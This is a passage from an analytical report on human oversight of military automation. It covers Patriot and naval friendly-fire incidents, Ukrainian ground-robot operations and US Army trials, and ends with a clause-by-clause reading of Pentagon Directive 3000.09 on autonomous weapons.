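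Keeping humans in charge also didn't result in anyone being held accountable for the deaths. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight, which he considers hindsight. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that its investigators also found violations of launch procedures. White's father, a former combat pilot, told the Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. It's hard to disagree with him. But defenders of human authority often accept some loss of accuracy in return for accountability, and here human authority provided very little accuracy or accountability.

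The two losses are evidence against counting a nominal supervisor as a safeguard. This does not mean that the Army should have removed the crews, since a Patriot without operators would presumably have fired at both aircraft as well.

### What changed and what didn't

The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war and hit no more friendly aircraft. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to get such approval, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The rule worked partly because Iraq launched no more missiles at the defended areas. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

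The British remedies were more modest. The commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the transponder could fail. These measures would make a friendly aircraft's safety less likely to depend on a Patriot operator's judgement, though they would not improve that judgement. They look like the best value of any remedy proposed.

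The Army added more oversight to the decisions leading up to a launch. It also added situations like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. He still found the training too short for such a complex job, and most of the changes were additions to old courses. Operators also moved to other posts before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 still happened, particularly when events departed from the script.

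The Defense Science Board's main remedy for Patriot itself was to give operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley is sceptical about part of this, writing that reliable human supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation" and that he no longer knows what adequate training for it would be. The two positions are compatible if involvement means giving the operator real work during an engagement. Hawley objected that automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which a person could influence the computer's choices, and closer monitoring would not address that.

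Hawley still supports highly automated defence against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm human operators. He wants crews to use hard cases to learn when to trust the machine, and designers to test prototypes with expert operators while they can still change the design. He says the Pentagon usually leaves most such testing until the system is nearly finished.

### Later friendly fire

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired a missile at each of two Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one aircraft after its crew had ejected. The second missed the other by one or two aircraft lengths. The Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable (Seck, 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*).

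Some of the causes were the same as in 2003. The ship's IFF system was faulty, and the data network linking ships and aircraft had been out for about three hours that evening. According to The Washington Times (2025), new operators had just come on shift and did not know about the IFF fault. Seck reports that people on the *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

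Investigators judged this case much more severely than those of 2003. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, and the Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. The difference seems fair, because the *Gettysburg* had several pieces of information showing that the aircraft were friendly, while the Patriot crew who fired at the Tornado had little information beyond the symbol and the aircraft's silence. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the official causes as too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the carrier group. These causes concern people and organisation, so the case is better evidence about human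 error in air defence than about excessive trust in a computer.

Two cases from 2026 are even less informative about automation. In March, during the American campaign against Iran, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". But Air Data News relays press reports that a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired the missiles, so a failure by a ground battery is not confirmed. On 4 December, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

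### How far a missile battery resembles a robot team

A Patriot crew and a soldier with several armed robots have much the same job. Both watch a machine that classifies objects, depend on radio links for any wider picture, and must step in on the rare occasions when the machine is wrong. The lessons about loose classification rules and rote training should apply to robots almost unchanged. So should the lesson of 2 April, because when a robot has several modes, an order can have unintended effects in many ways.

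The biggest difference between a Patriot battery and a ground robot is the time available to decide. A Patriot crew has to decide before an incoming missile arrives, but a ground robot can usually stop when it cannot identify a figure by the road, and its operator may be far enough away to be in no danger. The crew who fired at the Tornado had reason to think that hesitating might kill them. Sending an uninhabited vehicle ahead removes that pressure, and an army wastes part of the benefit if its rules let the robot fire as quickly as a threatened crew would. The benefit shrinks when soldiers are close behind the robot and depend on it for protection.

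Identifying people on the ground is harder than identifying aircraft. The Patriot system failed even though friendly aircraft carry transponders, fly published routes and appear in flight plans, and a farmer doesn't carry a transponder. A soldier with a camera can at least see the farmer, whereas the Patriot crew could see only a symbol, but this helps only while the soldier has time to look at each picture.

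The Patriot cases also provide little evidence about span of control. Several people supervised each of these engagements, and on 2 April people at two batteries and a command centre were all following what they took to be the same missile. A soldier running four robots would instead have to follow four different situations, with nobody else checking any of them.

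## Ground robots in Ukraine and in US Army trials

The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to judge a symbol on a screen. Most soldiers who run ground robots in Ukraine do slower work, such as sending ammunition to a trench. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports a Defence Ministry count of 31,769 missions for November 2026, or more than a thousand a day.

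### Supply runs under the drones

Ukraine uses ground robots because it has too few soldiers and because trucks no longer survive close to the front. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes front-line brigades at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and sectors where at most 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres. Russia also flies huge numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an on-board camera, often straight into a target. Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that these FPV drones have effectively ended the use of ordinary vehicles to deliver supplies, rotate troops and fetch the wounded.

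The ministry's monthly figures show how fast robots have taken over this work.

| Month in 2026 | Ground-robot missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| May | 14,059 |
| August | 25,136 |
| October | 31,398 |
| November | 31,769 |

The total for January to November was 203,019. These numbers come from a warring party, and its units have a reason to log as many missions as they can because each successful one earns points they can spend on equipment. Specialists from Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation cluster, check the entries, which should limit exaggeration. But the log includes only successful missions, so it leaves out robots that set off and never arrived.

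*Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the ministry contracted 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026 and that President Zelenskyy announced 50,000 for the whole year. If Ukraine had received all 50,000 by the end of November, each would have averaged about four logged missions. Late deliveries and robots that do other jobs probably explain part of this low average, but it still suggests that many robots don't last long.

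The ministry's count combines supply and evacuation missions. Farrell writes that the vast majority of missions are simple supply runs, and that the others include attack, reconnaissance, laying and clearing mines, and launching drones. Figures for the National Guard alone give a rough idea of the proportions. *Наземні роботи виконали понад 200 тисяч фронтових місій* (2026), from the Ukrainian news digest h.ua, reports that the Guard's units delivered almost 6,200 tonnes of cargo, evacuated 499 soldiers and set 143,000 mines and other obstacles.

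Those three numbers use different units, so they can't be combined into a percentage. If each supply robot carried 200 kilograms per trip and each evacuation robot carried one person, the cargo would have taken 31,000 trips, and evacuations would make up less than 2 per cent of supply and evacuation trips combined. Neither set of figures includes attacks, so their share is harder to estimate.

Crewed and uninhabited vehicles often share a job. On 25 April 2026, a 77-year-old woman was walking out of the contested ground near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, where Russian drones made an ordinary evacuation impossible. The army sent a robot, which caught up with her with a reconnaissance drone overhead. The robot's operator had painted "Grandma, get on!" on a blanket. Drones guided three other civilians from the area to a pickup point that a crewed vehicle could still reach, and soldiers took them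 away in an armoured vehicle.

Russia also uses ground robots for supply, but Ukraine's figures for Russian losses conflict. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. The total since 2022 should include the 2026 losses, so either the two counts use different definitions or one of them is wrong.

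### The assault near Lyptsi

Attacks by robots are a small part of this activity, but they bear most directly on who decides to use force. The best-documented attack took place in December 2024 near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. The Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard used ground robots and aircraft to attack a fortified Russian position in a forest, and sent no infantry in the first wave.

Almost everything known about the assault comes from the brigade. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) relied on the brigade's spokesperson, who did not specify the date or the positions destroyed. The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) and *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault*, from the state-linked outlet UNITED24 Media, both draw on interviews with the brigade's officers.

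1. The brigade commander asked whether the drone units could organise such an assault within a week. Between five and seven people began the planning.
2. The planners mapped exact routes from detailed aerial images, because a crater or trench can stop a ground robot. They needed new images almost daily, since one rainstorm could change the ground.
3. The units rehearsed the assault three times.
4. Two days before the attack, they moved the machines to their starting points.
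5. The attack lasted one or two hours. Aircraft dropped bombs and flew into targets while a ground robot fired a machine gun from its turret. Another ground robot drove up to the Russian defences and exploded. The blast also cleared trees that had hidden the position from the aircraft overhead.
6. Infantry then moved in and took the position, which Ukraine still held the following February.

An officer with the call sign "Mathematician" told The Counteroffensive that fewer than 100 soldiers took part and that they launched around 30 drones. That is up to three people per drone, counting planners, logisticians and support staff. The officer may have counted only the drones that attacked, because the article also mentions "dozens" of surveillance aircraft, which would hardly fit into a total of 30.

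A separate operator controlled each machine remotely, and the units used no swarm software. The operators sat in different places, stayed in constant contact and watched a shared video feed. The military would not say how they communicated. Under Murphy and Burke's rule from search and rescue, 30 machines with one camera or weapon each would need 61 people, about twice as many as one operator per machine.

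The brigade says it lost no machines to Russian fire or jamming, although UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones* describes mortar fire, falling bombs and FPV drones aimed at the ground robots. Mud caused more trouble than Russian attacks, bogging down one explosive robot on its way to the target and the robot with the turret on its way back. The Army Research Laboratory's simulators in the 2000s were least able to test this kind of problem.

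Neither outlet reports who authorised the firing. With one operator per machine, a person almost certainly aimed the gun and steered each explosive robot. It is less clear whether the operators decided for themselves when to fire or waited for an officer watching the shared feed to decide. An officer who could see several views at once might have caught a mistake that one operator missed, but could not have studied every picture with 30 machines in action. The planners had also assigned the targets beforehand, so they had already made many of the decisions when the machines set off.

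Lyptsi shows that people can keep direct control of a robot attack if an army assigns enough people to it. The conditions were favourable, though. The brigade chose the place and had days to prepare, and by its account the Russians had not expected ground robots. The brigade's success doesn't show that the same number of operators could cope with an attack the enemy had started.

### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

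By November 2026, the Russians had seen many more ground robots. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays reports from Russian Telegram channels that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had attacked with 28 armed robots: two with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with two anti-tank launchers each, and eight with explosives to detonate at the Russian positions.

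The Russian channels also say that their side repelled the attack. They have an interest in saying so, but writers sympathetic to Ukraine accept the claim. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, concludes that the Russian drones won this time, but expects the defeat to matter little because Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands.

*Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, from the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, calls this the first assault in history to use only robots, which overlooks the earlier one at Lyptsi. It argues that the real victory was the precedent, since no Ukrainian infantryman took part and so none died. Sparing the infantry is a real benefit, but an attack that takes no ground saves lives only if a commander would otherwise have sent people to make it, and a commander might not have.

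The same corps had much more success when it combined robots with soldiers. Between March and October 2026, it pushed Russian forces back from Lyman in a counteroffensive called Operation Vivaldi. According to *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026), robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers still had to ride in on armoured trucks and hold the ground. Crewed and uninhabited aircraft also played a large part.

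Estimates of how much ground they took differ more than threefold. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power*, puts it at about 34 square miles (88 square kilometres). The corps claims 277 square kilometres, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). EconoTimes adds that Reuters could not verify Ukrainian accounts of the fighting, although independent analysts had recorded changes on the map. Christopher Tuck of King's College London told Reuters that the operation was a local success but not a decisive change in the war.

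The corps's claims about its robots also need care. A battalion commander estimated that they handled about 80 per cent of its front-line supply. The commander of a robot strike unit said that in Vivaldi they handled up to 80 per cent of supply and 90 per cent of evacuations of wounded soldiers. Both men serve in formations that took part, so the second estimate does little to confirm the first. 24 Канал also says that the robots replaced about 6,000 infantry. Even if they kept that many soldiers off the most dangerous routes, the army would not have gained 6,000 soldiers for other work, because it needed people to drive, repair and reload the robots.

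### What jamming moves to the machine

A teleoperated robot sends video to its operator over one radio signal and receives commands over another. An enemy can jam either signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency. Ground robots are easier to cut off than aircraft because hills and trees block their signals even without jamming. 24 Канал calls jamming the main obstacle to larger robot attacks.

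An army can try to protect the link by controlling the robot through a fibre-optic cable that it unrolls behind it. Radio noise can't affect the cable, but the cable can snag or break. The army can also use satellites, whose signals come from above, so fewer hills block them. Reuters reported that many of the machines in Operation Vivaldi relied on Starshield, a military satellite service from the American company SpaceX. But using Starshield makes Ukraine depend on a foreign supplier to keep the connection open.

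The alternative is a robot that depends less on the link. Designers can give it software to keep driving when the signal drops, or to find and attack targets as well. Both are often called "autonomy", but they solve different problems. A supply robot that loses its link has to avoid ditches and reach a known trench, and if its software fails, the soldiers there lose a load of ammunition. A weapon that selects its own targets has to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a mistake can kill civilians.

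Most ground robot missions in Ukraine are supply runs, so robots that could drive themselves would solve most of the problem that jamming creates. An army could use them without letting any machine choose whom to attack. Evacuation is harder because a wounded passenger may need someone to decide whether to wait, turn back or take a more dangerous route, but it does not involve a decision to kill either.

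24 Канал describes a tactic that the Third Army Corps calls "Griffin". A heavy drone carries a ground robot more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines and sets it down, and the robot then reportedly drives itself to a target that people have already chosen. Axe dates what was apparently the first such drop to July 2026. The battalion commander quoted by EconoTimes also describes a drone dropping a robot loaded with explosives, but does not say how the robot found its way afterwards, so the evidence that Griffin robots drive themselves is thin.

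If the description is right, the human decides which target to attack and the machine decides how to get there. For a supply robot, that would be ordinary waypoint control or light supervision. But a robot full of explosives attacks by reaching its target, and Van Diggelen and colleagues would probably treat it like their guided torpedo, with the moral decision made at launch. The comparison works well for a bunker that soldiers have watched all morning, but much less well for a place where people come and go.

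A robot moving at walking pace takes about 12 minutes to drive one kilometre. An operator with a working link can watch the target during that time and stop the attack if a civilian appears, but without a link the robot explodes on the basis of a decision made 12 minutes earlier. The woman whom the robot rescued in April had been walking for hours through the same part of the front, and a machine programmed only with a route and a target would not have stopped for her.

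None of these reports describes a ground robot that picked its own human target. Drones that attack other aircraft may be more autonomous. UNITED24 Media reports that an AI-powered interceptor drone brought down a Geran-5, a Russian jet-powered attack drone, but does not say what the software did. Letting software control the final approach is much easier to justify against such a target, because it has nobody aboard and few bystanders are near it.

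The platoon commander who ran ground robots at Lyptsi, a 22-year-old with the call sign "Happy", said in early 2025 that drones could not yet make most decisions without a human. He thought it was only a matter of time before somebody made a big mistake. Jamming makes that more likely because it increases the pressure for autonomy when the operator can see least. The American directive addresses this by forbidding certain weapons to select new targets when the link is lost, but it provides no way to update a decision that a human made before the signal dropped.

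### First contact without blood

The US Army came to a similar idea through peacetime experiments. In the summer of 2023, General James Rainey, who then led the command responsible for the Army's future forces, told soldiers that they "should never again trade blood for first contact". First contact is when a force finds out where the enemy is, often because the enemy has opened fire or a vehicle has hit a mine. Rainey gave the example of a river crossing, where the soldiers on the assault bridge should not be the ones to discover the ambush.

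Judson (2023), in *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans*, describes the Army's subsequent plan to stop treating robots as separate pieces of equipment and build units in which people and machines fight together. Rainey wanted to save humans for "ethical decision-making in combat" and said that the Army would never hand this to a robot. His deputy, Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, was less sure how to divide the other work. He thought the robot's purpose might sometimes be to put the human in a good position, and the human's purpose might sometimes be to do the same for the robot, as with a working dog.

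Rainey's two aims can conflict. A robot that makes first contact is ahead of the people, where their view is poorest and their link to it is most likely to fail. This hardly matters if the robot only has to find the enemy, because drawing fire is enough to show that the enemy is there. If it also has to shoot back, someone must make the ethical decision through its camera or have made it earlier.

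The Robotic Combat Vehicle was the Army's main attempt to build a large machine for this job. The Army first planned light, medium and heavy versions, the heaviest weighing 20 to 30 tons, that would travel ahead of crewed armoured vehicles. It later reduced the plan to one light vehicle. In 2025 it halted the programme without fielding any, the second time in 16 years that it had given up on a large armed robot.

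*101st soldiers use drones to drop grappling hooks, breach razor wire* (Seck, 2026) describes soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division using drones for a job that engineers would otherwise do by hand. One officer said that the Army should treat drones like ammunition, and estimated that a brigade in sustained combat would need 1,000 to 1,500 of them a week. That is about 140 to 215 a day, far too many for a staff to plan for each one.

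### The breaching trials at Fort Bragg

Breaching means opening a path through mines, wire or ditches while the enemy watches and fires. Sampson (2026), in *The US Army goes into the breach — without soldiers*, calls it one of the Army's deadliest missions. The enemy put the obstacle there, so it knows where the engineers must come. They have to find the mines, get explosives or a plough to the obstacle, and clear a lane for the attacking force.

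It is therefore a good test of the first-contact idea. In August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg in North Carolina tried out robots for the task in an experiment called Project Sandhills 2.0. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) lists autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment, swarms of drones, mine detectors and defences against enemy drones, all working on the same problem. Soldiers operated small drones called Bumblebee V2 and planned their flight routes.

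These machines would mainly take engineers at the obstacle, and the drivers who bring up their equipment, out of danger. The people still needed include drone operators, planners and those who maintain the trucks. One turret for shooting down drones also needed a human to authorise its use, which is management by consent applied to a target with nobody aboard. This requirement is cautious, but if many drones arrive at once, the soldiers at the breach may not have time to wait for each approval.

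An engineer who operates a machine from a screen instead of working in the minefield is much safer, but is still occupied full time. The machines in the trials would reduce the number of soldiers a brigade needs only if one operator could run several of them, and the laboratory experiments give little reason to expect that in combat. The Army may well think the added safety is worthwhile even if it frees nobody, but it should not count the soldiers it protects this way as available for other work.

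A training range also has no enemy trying to destroy the robots. Near Lyman, the enemy apparently stopped 28 robots. A fair test at Fort Bragg would record how many robots got stuck, how many lost their links, how often soldiers had to go forward to rescue one, and whether the lane was open at the end. Whether the lane was open matters most, because a robot that breaks down in a half-cleared lane adds to the obstacle.

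The Army will have another chance to collect such figures. In July 2026, it chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields under fire while their controllers are out of sight, and it plans to assess the prototypes in early 2027. It is also setting up a command for autonomous systems and wants to field robots for breaching, resupply and other jobs by fiscal 2028.

Retired Colonel Dave Rowland and retired Command Sergeant Major Brian Hester argue, in Oliverio's summary, that individual robots will change little, and that autonomy matters once a brigade has enough machines doing enough missions to fight differently. They imagine some robots going ahead of crewed units to find enemy positions, obstacles and usable routes, while others carry supplies over exposed ground.

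Evidence from Ukraine supports using ground robots for supply, where 30,000 missions a month allow an army to keep trucks off the worst roads. The evidence is weaker for combat, because Ukraine's large robot assault failed and its successful one needed an operator for every machine. Using robots at scale will require a great many operators unless autonomy improves, and if it does, each operator will see less of what the machines do.

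### The plans of the 2000s beside the practice

Barnes and Evans's prediction of mixed forces has held up well. The April rescue near Lyman used a ground robot, drones and a crewed armoured vehicle, and nobody involved seems to have found the combination unusual.

The researchers were also right about the burden on operators. At Lyptsi, the brigade gave each machine an operator who ran no other vehicle, and kept the operators in contact with one another. None of these accounts describes a soldier controlling several robots while fighting alongside the platoon, as Young and Kott imagined.

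Their forecast that robots would need more exacting plans is partly right. The Lyptsi operation took days of mapping and rehearsal for at most two hours of action. An officer who planned it said that robots removed the need to allow for combat stress and shock, but required far more attention to communications and terrain. Planners can't prepare this thoroughly for supply runs made a thousand times a day.

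The planners were wrong mainly about which robots would come first. Armed vehicles of 10 to 15 tons were central to Future Combat Systems, which also included two-ton "mules" to carry supplies. The mule turned out to be the better idea, since most of the robots now in use carry food, water and ammunition, but they are smaller and cheaper than the Army had planned. The heaviest machines at Lyptsi weighed about 1,000 pounds.

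Cheap aerial drones explain much of this. A large armed robot keeps its crew out of danger, but it is expensive and an FPV drone can wreck it. An FPV drone can also destroy a small carrier, but an army that has contracted for tens of thousands of carriers can send another. A sergeant who helped run the Lyptsi assault said, "Lose one, build another." Draper and colleagues considered how to protect a scarce robot and its mission, whereas Ukraine's commanders plan for losing robots.

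Another reason supply came first is that carrying water requires no rules of engagement and no judgement about who is a civilian. The robot's operator can make a serious mistake, such as leading the enemy to a hidden trench, but seldom one that raises the question of who may kill whom. The 203,019 missions are therefore strong evidence that remotely operated robots are useful, but almost no evidence about whether human authority over weapons works, because in nearly all of them nobody had to exercise it.

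### The case for uninhabited units on their own

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, disputes the assumption behind all of this, at least for the US Navy, that crewed and uninhabited forces belong together. His group ran wargames for the Navy and concluded that it should rely more on units made up entirely of uninhabited vehicles. In *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force* (Fabey, 2026), Clark says that teaming makes both parts of the team worse and wastes the advantages of each.

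His main example is stealth. A submarine or an F-35 fighter survives partly because the enemy can't find it, and an uninhabited companion that is easier to detect reveals the position of both. The Navy could make the companion equally stealthy and give it enough range to keep up, but then it would be complex and expensive. Companions were meant to be numerous and expendable, but the Navy could afford only a few of these and would hesitate to lose them.

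This is a good argument about machines that must travel beside a crew, but a weaker one about other ways of working together. Clark accepts, for example, that an uninhabited vessel could usefully carry extra missiles for a group of warships. The evidence also comes from wargames, whose results depend on what the designers assume about sensors, weapons and communications. A game in which communications links seldom fail will make uninhabited units look better than they would under heavy jamming.

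Ukraine's practice is closer to Clark's view than the word "team" suggests. A supply robot usually replaces a truck on a dangerous road rather than driving alongside one. At Lyptsi, the machines attacked alone for an hour or two before the infantry followed, so the robots did not have to match the soldiers' pace or keep out of their line of fire.

On land, however, somebody eventually has to hold the ground. Infantry did this at Lyptsi and in Operation Vivaldi, while the 28 robots near Lyman had no infantry with them and apparently took no ground. These few battles can't show whether infantry made the difference, since the defenders near Lyman were also better prepared for ground robots. Ships rarely have to occupy anything, so the Navy could reasonably reach a different conclusion from the Army.

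An uninhabited unit can still have humans in charge of it. Clark's proposal concerns where the crews are, not who approves an attack, but the two are connected in practice. Soldiers or sailors close to a robot can reach it over a short link and may be able to see what it has found. If the nearest person is hundreds of miles away, the link is longer, the enemy has more chances to cut it, and nobody is there to see the target. Commanders of such a unit would have to make more decisions before it left port.

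## The US rules on human judgment over autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a human to approve each attack, so American commanders are already allowed to make their decisions before an uninhabited weapon sets off. The department first issued the directive in November 2012, and the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. Because it is departmental policy, not a statute, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

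### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, meaning who identifies a particular target or group of targets for attack. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means the operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

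A human operator must select the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon. The weapon's software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the munition in its last seconds. The operator may select a group instead of an individual target, but it has to be a particular group, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks, rather than any tank of a given model.

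Management by consent roughly corresponds to the semi-autonomous category, and management by exception to the operator-supervised one. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers only who selects the targets, not how well they choose. An operator who would click "accept" on any target the software proposed still counts as having selected each target they accept.

### "Appropriate levels"

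The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate", or specify whether the judgment should be the commander's or the operator's, or how long before the shot it may be made. Officials who review a design check that it allows for such judgment in both the planning and the use of the weapon. A commander who chooses the street, the hour and the type of target in the morning may therefore have exercised the required judgment over a shot that the weapon fires in the afternoon.

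Requiring a human to approve every attack would contradict the rest of the directive, which defines autonomous weapons as those that attack without further action by an operator and sets out how to get such a weapon approved.

The US rules require an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator.

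The vague wording has a reasonable defence, since a gun that shoots down incoming rockets needs less human attention per shot than one in a crowded street, and a fixed rule would be wrong for one of them. But a standard that changes with every weapon makes it hard for a reviewer to reject one. The directive also instructs reviewers not to be too cautious, stating that minimising failures doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking anything.

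### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces field it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

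At the first review, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment, takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and has a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they check that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and have shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. If the department later changes the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets so much that the weapon falls outside its approval, the process starts again.

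Four uses are exempt from this review:

1. semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend an occupied base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend uninhabited vehicles on operations
4. autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force

The last three exemptions apply only when the target is "materiel", meaning equipment, not people. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing, purchasing and legal review.

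Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the second exemption, so senior officials need not review the kind of weapon that killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Letting a machine respond to a salvo of missiles is reasonable, but the exemption relies on the operator's supervision, which failed in 2003.

Other systems fall outside the directive altogether, including mines, unarmed vehicles, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies covered cyber weapons and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

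If the directive applied in Ukraine, it would not cover the supply robots, however autonomous they became. It also would not cover the mines that other robots lay, although a mine explodes when someone comes near it, without an operator selecting the target.

In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review. The general requirement for human judgment still applies, but the waiver removes the main occasion for anyone outside the weapon's own programme to check whether the weapon meets it.

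### One robot, three configurations

Suppose the patrol's scout vehicle now carries a machine gun. In the first setup, its software finds people with weapons and outlines them on a screen, a soldier picks one, and the robot aims and fires. In the second, the robot picks the person itself and fires after ten seconds unless the soldier cancels. In the third, the soldier sends it down a street unsupervised for an hour, programmed to fire at anyone carrying a rifle.

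| Configuration | Category in the directive | Senior review for use against people? | Senior review for use against drones attacking the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier selects each target | Semi-autonomous | No | No |
| Robot selects, soldier can cancel | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes | No |
| Robot selects, nobody watches | Autonomous | Yes | Yes |

The directive does not forbid any of the three. The third would have to pass both reviews and comply with the law of war. A robot that fires at anyone with a rifle might do that in a trench system that civilians left long ago, but it is hard to see how it could in a town where farmers and policemen also carry rifles.

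Under the exemptions, the robot in the second configuration needs no senior review to shoot down a drone that is attacking the robot itself or a crewed vehicle beside it. Read literally, though, the exemptions would seem to require review for a gun intended to protect soldiers walking next to the robot, because soldiers are neither a base nor a vehicle. Officials may well interpret the text more generously.

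A robot that offers all three configurations as settings needs the review, because having any autonomous mode is enough to require it. Commanders in the field also need approval to modify a semi-autonomous robot to work autonomously. This matters more as software replaces hardware, since the first two configurations may differ by a few lines of code.

The classification also does not depend on how busy the operator is, and the directive sets no limit on the number of robots per operator or the pace of decisions. A soldier could run ten robots in the first configuration, approving a target every six seconds, and all ten would be semi-autonomous and exempt. Another soldier could give full attention to a single robot in the second configuration, and that robot would need approval from three senior officials. Given the evidence on span of control, the second soldier may well be exercising more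 judgment than the first.

### Screens and training

The directive requires controls that trained operators can easily understand, a display that gives feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2012 version, which Barnes and colleagues quote in their 2017 report, had nearly the same requirements. The 2023 version adds that the display could, for example, clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take.

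That addition would have helped on 2 April 2003 if Hawley's account is right, because the officer who ordered the launchers to ready did not realise that the system would then fire by itself. It would have done little to protect the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had little other information to check the symbol on their screen against, and none of the three rules requires a second source.

The armed services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment, and must teach them the system's limits under realistic conditions. Again, the directive sets no numerical standard. Officials could introduce one at the second senior review, where they must verify that tests have shown the controls and training allow for human judgment. To do so, they could ask how many of the machine's planted errors the operators corrected and how many of its correct choices they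 overturned, though the directive doesn't require this.

### What happened to the lost-link rule

The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uninhabited vehicles to plan for lost contact, for example through jamming. If contact was lost, the weapon must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this rule, so anyone who cites Directive 3000.09 for it is relying on the 2012 text, which the department has cancelled.

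The practical change is smaller than it sounds. If a soldier selects a man with a rifle as a target and jamming then cuts the link to the robot, either version of the rules allows a semi-autonomous robot to attack that man but not his companion. A robot designed to choose new targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode, so it must now go through the senior review.

However, the 2023 version removed some protection. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is *intended* to do, so a robot that lost its link and, because of a fault, began choosing its own targets would still count as semi-autonomous. The 2012 rule required designers to guard against this specific failure. The 2023 version covers it only through a general duty to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels", and includes jamming and poor communications in a long list of possible causes.

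Neither version fully deals with a decision to attack that becomes outdated while the weapon is on its way to the target. The time limit comes closest, since a weapon that can't finish in time must stop or ask the operator, and one without a communications link can only stop. A commander could use this rule to give every attack an expiry time. If a robot takes 12 minutes to reach a bunker, a 15-minute expiry time would allow the attack but not an hour's wait at the bunker before exploding, though it would not protect a civilian who arrived shortly before the robot did.

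### The Senate committee's framework

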